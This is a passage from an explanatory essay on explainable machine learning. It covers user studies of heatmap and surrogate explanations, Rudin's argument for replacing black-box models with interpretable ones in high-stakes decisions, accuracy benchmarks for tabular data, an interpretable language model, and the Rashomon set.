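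The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The true difference could be anywhere from zero to 15 points. This is a problem for developers, who may well be choosing between methods that differ by about this much.

Even with fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, people's predictions were on average little better than guesses, but 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were fully correct.

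The experiment involved no trained model, so the researchers could set exactly how correct each explanation was. With a large network, nobody usually knows how correct an explanation is. Every participant had a heatmap, so we can't tell whether poor heatmaps were useless or worse than having none.

### Rules or weights?

Slack and colleagues found that people did better with decision trees than with linear models, but other researchers have found the opposite. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) argue that the better choice depends on the data and the task. They trained small networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six properties each. They explained each network with a surrogate, either a small decision tree ("rules") or a linear model ("weights"). On the examples they selected, each surrogate agreed with its network 90% of the time.

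The 340 participants predicted the networks' outputs, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. For mushrooms, participants who could see the explanation were right 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. For wine, participants who had to remember the explanation did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%).

Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the advantage of rules for mushrooms partly to the data, whose patterns are less linear than those in the wine data. The function f is similar, since a tree can express it but a sum of separate weights can't.

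When people had to work from memory, accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points with the decision tree's rules but did not fall significantly with weights. Interviews with 24 students suggest a possible reason. Students who used rules had to remember each property, its threshold and where to go next, while many who used weights remembered only which properties counted for or against a class, and roughly how much.

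People found it much harder to change a network's output. When they had to alter one property of a wine so that the network would put it in the other class, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, weights and rules did not differ significantly. People who used rules tended to make smaller changes, probably because they were aiming just past the tree's thresholds, but the network's own thresholds could be elsewhere. If a surrogate tree puts the minimum income for a loan at $50,000 and the network's actual minimum is $53,000, an applicant who reads the tree correctly and raises her income to $51,000 will still be refused.

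With only six properties, either surrogate could fit on a screen. An explanation of a model with thousands of inputs would have to leave most of them out, and the comparison might depend more on which inputs were omitted than on whether people saw rules or weights.

### Is prediction the same as understanding?

Hase and Bansal hold that if people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, they understand why it produces its outputs. But people can predict correctly for the wrong reasons. Baer and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked participants what pattern the AI had used. Of the 23 people who predicted accurately with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. Some of the other 11 may have recognised the pattern without being able to put it into words, but probably not all of them did.

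This could easily happen with the lender's model. Someone who believed the earlier house-and-guarantor rule would predict 81% of the model's outputs correctly, enough to count as an accurate predictor by Baer and colleagues' standard.

A tester could expose this mistake by asking her about applicants with a steady income and low debts but no house, whom she would wrongly expect the lender to refuse. Asking whether a decision would change if something about the applicant changed can also expose it, and Woodward would expect an explanation to answer such questions.

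It also matters whether people can see the model during the test. Someone can follow the tree to the right output for (1,0,1,1) without noticing that her debts made no difference. Slack and colleagues' participants had the model in front of them, so their success shows that they could carry out its steps. Hase and Bansal took the explained examples away before the students made their predictions, so the students had to rely on something general they had learned, which some found hard to remember.

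People can also understand a model and still predict its output badly. They may know exactly how a network works but make an arithmetic mistake. Of the 17 people who described the right pattern with the 85% heatmaps, 9 scored below 80%, perhaps because the highlighting sometimes misled them.

It is therefore reasonable to require that an explanation of how a model behaves at least help people predict its outputs. Slack and colleagues, and Baer and colleagues, defend their tests in roughly these terms. But prediction is the wrong test for an explanation of the mechanism, because someone who has memorised the rule list can predict every output of the network for f without knowing that h1 and h2 exist. To test whether she understands the mechanism, we could ask what the network would output for (1,0,1,1) if h2 were set to 0.

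### From predictions to decisions

Most people who use a model want to make a good decision rather than predict the model's output, and a good decision also requires knowledge of the world. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish tasks that depend on the explanation alone, such as checking an output against a rule, from tasks that also require this knowledge, such as noticing when a system is about to make a mistake.

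Bastani and colleagues give an example of an explanation helping someone interpret a model's predictions. Their decision tree classified some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as at low risk of diabetes if they also had an unrelated diagnosis, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to prevent diabetes. Someone could have predicted the tree's output perfectly without suspecting this.

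Experiments with decision tasks have been less encouraging. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024), students screened job applicants with advice from an AI, and some also saw heatmaps explaining that advice. In an experiment with 143 students and no time limit, the heatmaps did not improve the students' decisions. The quality of the decisions depended on whether the advice was correct.

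Studies of experts have often measured time or preference instead of prediction. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) includes interviews with two clinicians, who spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP explanations and over 30 seconds on those from a method called AraucanaXAI. We can't tell from these times whether the clinicians found SHAP clearer or just gave it less thought.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found that professionals who agreed with a model's recommendation took a median of 48 seconds per case without an explanation and 38 seconds with one. The study interprets the faster decisions as a sign of over-reliance. The explained cases were the last five of ten, so practice may also have made decisions faster. The time saved is useful only if the recommendation is right, and agreeing faster leaves less time to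 notice an error.

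## Should a black box be explained or replaced?

If explanations of a network help its users so little, a lender or hospital could stop using the network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends this wherever a wrong decision could do serious harm. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

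Rudin takes an explanation of a black box to be a second model, or surrogate, that copies most of its behaviour. If the copy matched the original on every input, we could use the copy and discard the original. Otherwise, the copy is wrong about some inputs, and we can't trust an explanation that may be wrong. Rudin also says that when the data consist of meaningful features, much simpler models often predict about as well as complex ones. In those cases, we would lose little accuracy by training an interpretable model instead.

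The first step of the argument holds for f, because the rule list matches the network on all sixteen inputs and a lender who had the list wouldn't need the network. But Rudin's conclusion that explanations "must be wrong" depends on defining them as copies of the model. "She was approved because she has a house and a guarantor" is exactly true of the network's decision about (1,0,1,1), yet it couldn't replace the network because it covers only four of the sixteen inputs. Sufficient reasons like this one are accurate without making the network unnecessary, although they are hard to compute for large networks.

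The second step also needs more justification. A surrogate that agrees with its model on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, but anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular applicant. Even when they agree, they can produce the same output for different reasons.

### The right output from the wrong feature

Suppose a black box approves exactly those applicants who own a house. The table shows how many of its 1,000 applicants have a house, a guarantor, both or neither.

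| | Guarantor | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| House | 450 | 50 |
| No house | 50 | 450 |

The surrogate "approve everyone who has a guarantor" matches the black box's decisions for the 450 applicants who have both advantages and the 450 who have neither, which is 90% of the total. But the black box never uses guarantors, so the surrogate gives the wrong reason for all 1,000 decisions. An applicant with neither advantage who then found a guarantor would still be refused.

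The 100 disagreements reveal the mistake, because the black box's decision follows the house in all of them. Testing the four combinations equally often would also reveal it, since the surrogate matches the black box on only two. Fidelity of 90% is therefore weak evidence about the black box's reasons if the features usually occur together in the data.

Rudin thinks something similar happened with COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. That model depended on race as well as age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores vary nonlinearly with age, a linear model misses part of age's effect, and its race term may capture the rest because race and age are correlated. Rudin would call such a surrogate a summary of predictions rather than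 an explanation. A summary can still show that one group gets high scores more often, which matters even if the tool doesn't use race as an input.

Some of Rudin's other arguments don't depend on surrogates. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. The three-rule CORELS list needs only age, sex and the number of earlier offences, so only about 3% would have an error. A judge can also see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Rudin thinks the main obstacle to replacing such tools is commercial, because a company can hardly charge for each use of three rules that anyone can read.

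### Surrogates as idealisations

A surrogate computes its output differently from the black box and sometimes gets a different output, so it may seem no better than an excuse invented after the fact. The philosopher Will Fleisher calls this general complaint the rationalisation objection. He replies that scientists also gain understanding from idealised models, such as Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, though no real gas obeys it exactly.

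This reply works better for some surrogates than for others. The earlier house-and-guarantor rule is a fairly harmless simplification for (1,0,1,1), but the surrogate in the table gets the only relevant feature wrong. Telling the harmless falsehood from the harmful one requires testing the black box.

The analogy is also imperfect in a way that favours Rudin, because a lender can replace a network with a rule list, while a physicist can't replace a gas with Boyle's law. Anyone who defends surrogates as idealisations therefore still has to say why we should keep the black box. An applicant or an outside auditor can simply answer that they don't get to choose the model. The lender does, so it needs a better reason, such as a real gain in accuracy.

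Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares rule lists and small trees that imitate a black box to toy models, the very simple models scientists use to get a basic understanding of something complex. He notes that scientific models, whether toy or full-scale, represent something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model. He judges a surrogate by its use to people, so it only has to approximate the black box's outputs and needn't work the same way inside. He thinks such global surrogates are a better basis for understanding than local explanations, which can change when the sampling is repeated.

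One of his examples shows how close explaining a black box is to replacing it. He counts the rule lists of Letham's team as toy surrogates. But the team trained its stroke-prediction list on patient outcomes, not on another model's predictions, so a hospital could use the list without a black box.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends the use of post hoc methods in scientific research if researchers acknowledge that the explanations are approximate and check them against evidence. Like Boge and Mosig, Oh separates understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. A rough explanation of a network may suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which an experiment can then confirm or refute even if the explanation described the network badly.

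This seems right for laboratories, but courts are different. If an explanation misleads a biologist, her experiment fails and she tries something else, but a defendant has no experiment to expose the error. Oh's defence also assumes that researchers have access to the model and that it already fits the phenomenon well, so it doesn't extend to a secret tool like COMPAS.

### What would a simpler model cost in accuracy?

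Rudin's confidence in simple models comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its simple models, which helped it find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin applies the claim to noisy problems, where the same inputs can have different outcomes, as when two people with identical records leave prison and only one reoffends. She accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language, where the input determines the right label, as with a picture of a chair. Her simple models include optimised trees and additive models, but plain linear models are often too rigid. She cites Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac and found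 that an additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

The 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues, which covers sixteen interpretable methods and 216 datasets, supports the point about linear models. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, did best, and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 classification datasets, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and most of the other methods performed similarly. The benchmark doesn't include black boxes, so it can't show how much more accurate they might be. A program that searches for optimal sparse trees took up to a hundred times as long to run as an ordinary tree learner, and produced trees that were much smaller and very slightly less accurate.

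*TabAbax* (2026) compares linear models directly with black boxes. It reports results for 41 methods on 142 datasets, and the table shows four of those methods. A lead of 400 Elo points means that one method should beat another 91% of the time (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The gap is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the listed method's, averaged over datasets.

| Method | Elo, classification | Gap | Elo, predicting numbers | Gap |
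|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,405 | 9.7% | 1,498 | 3.5% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,090 | 23.3% | 1,100 | 10.5% |
| Random forest, tuned | 940 | 28.1% | 917 | 14.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | 918 | 32.2% | 741 | 25.3% |

Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, a large network trained in advance to make predictions from new tables. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small trees. In classification, the linear model's rating implies that it would beat the random forest about 47% of the time and Kumo-Tabular about 6% of the time. When the task is to predict a number, it would beat Kumo-Tabular only about 1% of the time.

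Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks had made little progress on many noisy problems. These results make that hard to accept for tabular data in general, though the leaderboard doesn't separate noisy problems from the rest. They also count against the earlier suggestion that logistic regression usually comes close to the best model. They don't test the narrower claim about additive models and optimised trees, because the 41 methods include neither.

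Elo ratings are based on which method wins, so a method can earn a high rating through small but consistent advantages. The size of the gap in error also needs careful interpretation, because the best method differs from one dataset to the next. If error means 1 minus the AUC, a 32% gap could be the difference between an AUC of 0.90 and one of 0.93. That might matter a lot to a hospital but little to a lender whose data are full of mistakes. It is sensible to train a good interpretable model and a black box on the same data, measure the difference, and then decide whether it justifies the black box.

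Some researchers try to reduce the difference by making networks more readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder to find meaningful features. The network beat conventional interpretable models on nearly every dataset in its tests, and matched XGBoost or did slightly worse. But readers need someone to describe the features such a network has learned, whereas the conditions in a rule list are already in the applicant's file.

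### Language models built to be interpretable

Nobody has a rule list that can write an essay, so Rudin's advice is harder to follow for language. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to build interpretability into the training of a language model with 8 billion weights, Steerling-8B. They created a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts and added a layer that expresses the network's internal state in terms of concepts. The score of each word (or part of a word) that the model might write next is then an exact sum:

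```
score of a word = contributions of all the concepts + remainder
```

If "cooking" contributes 2.0, "Italy" 0.5 and the remainder 1.5, the score is 4.0, and removing "Italy" at this layer lowers it to 3.5. A LIME surrogate only estimates such effects, but this model computes its score by adding these contributions.

But the sum explains only the last step. In this example, the remainder makes up 37.5% of the score and has no label. The layers that determine how strongly "cooking" is present are as hard to read as those of any other network. Labels can also be incomplete, for example if the variable for "sports" also carries information about gender. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim total transparency.

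On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance by a small, fixed amount. This is good evidence that a language model can be made somewhat interpretable without severely weakening it. But the comparison doesn't include the strongest models, and Steerling-8B gives its users far less of an explanation than a rule list does. Today, an opaque language model can therefore be replaced only by a partly labelled one.

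### One model among many

Even a perfectly readable model may be only one of many that fit the data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set consists of all the models whose loss, or error on the data, is close to the lowest:

```
m is in the Rashomon set if  loss(m) ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest loss
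```

The user chooses ε (epsilon). As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) stresses, nobody assumes that any model in the set is the truth.

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why simple models can be accurate. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain models with other virtues, such as simplicity or fairness. Suppose a score has one weight, and its best value is 2.4. If any value from 1.9 to 2.9 predicts nearly as well, we can use 2, but if only values from 2.3 to 2.5 do, we can't use a whole number. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that we should expect simpler models to perform well when the data is noisy.

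A Rashomon set with many members may still contain no simple ones. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two datasets and set ε to 0.15. Sixteen models qualified for Californian house prices and 27 for wine quality, all of them large ensembles of trees. No linear model qualified. The 85 candidates did not include additive models or optimised trees, the kinds Rudin prefers, which might have done better.

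Spieker and colleagues also tested whether SHAP and LIME reveal how the models in a set differ. SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% to 12% of comparisons, but in roughly 70% of those cases the models' actual sensitivities did not differ in the same way. LIME almost always gave every model the same top feature. Either one feature really dominated or LIME hid the differences, and it is unclear from the experiment which.

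The Rashomon set also limits what a correct explanation can tell us about the data. Suppose all 1,000 applicants in the earlier table received loans. Of those with both a house and a guarantor, 90% repaid, compared with 50% of those with only one and 10% of those with neither. One model predicts that homeowners will repay, and another predicts that people with guarantors will. Each model makes the correct prediction for 860 borrowers, and no rule based on these two features can do better.

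"Only the house matters" perfectly explains the first model, as "only the guarantor matters" does the second. Both statements are false of the borrowers, because a house and a guarantor each raised the repayment rate by 40 percentage points, whether or not the borrower had the other. Replacing a black box with a simple model would not prevent people from mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about the borrowers, because both of these models are already one-line rules.

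Rudin accepts that an interpretable model doesn't necessarily reveal causes. To find out which features matter in the world, she recommends measuring their importance across many good models, or comparing people who are nearly identical except for one feature. Comparing the repayment rates of the four groups is an example of the second method. It shows that both features are associated with repayment, which neither model shows. But it can't show that finding a guarantor would make anyone more likely to repay, because people with guarantors may differ from the others in ways the lender never recorded.
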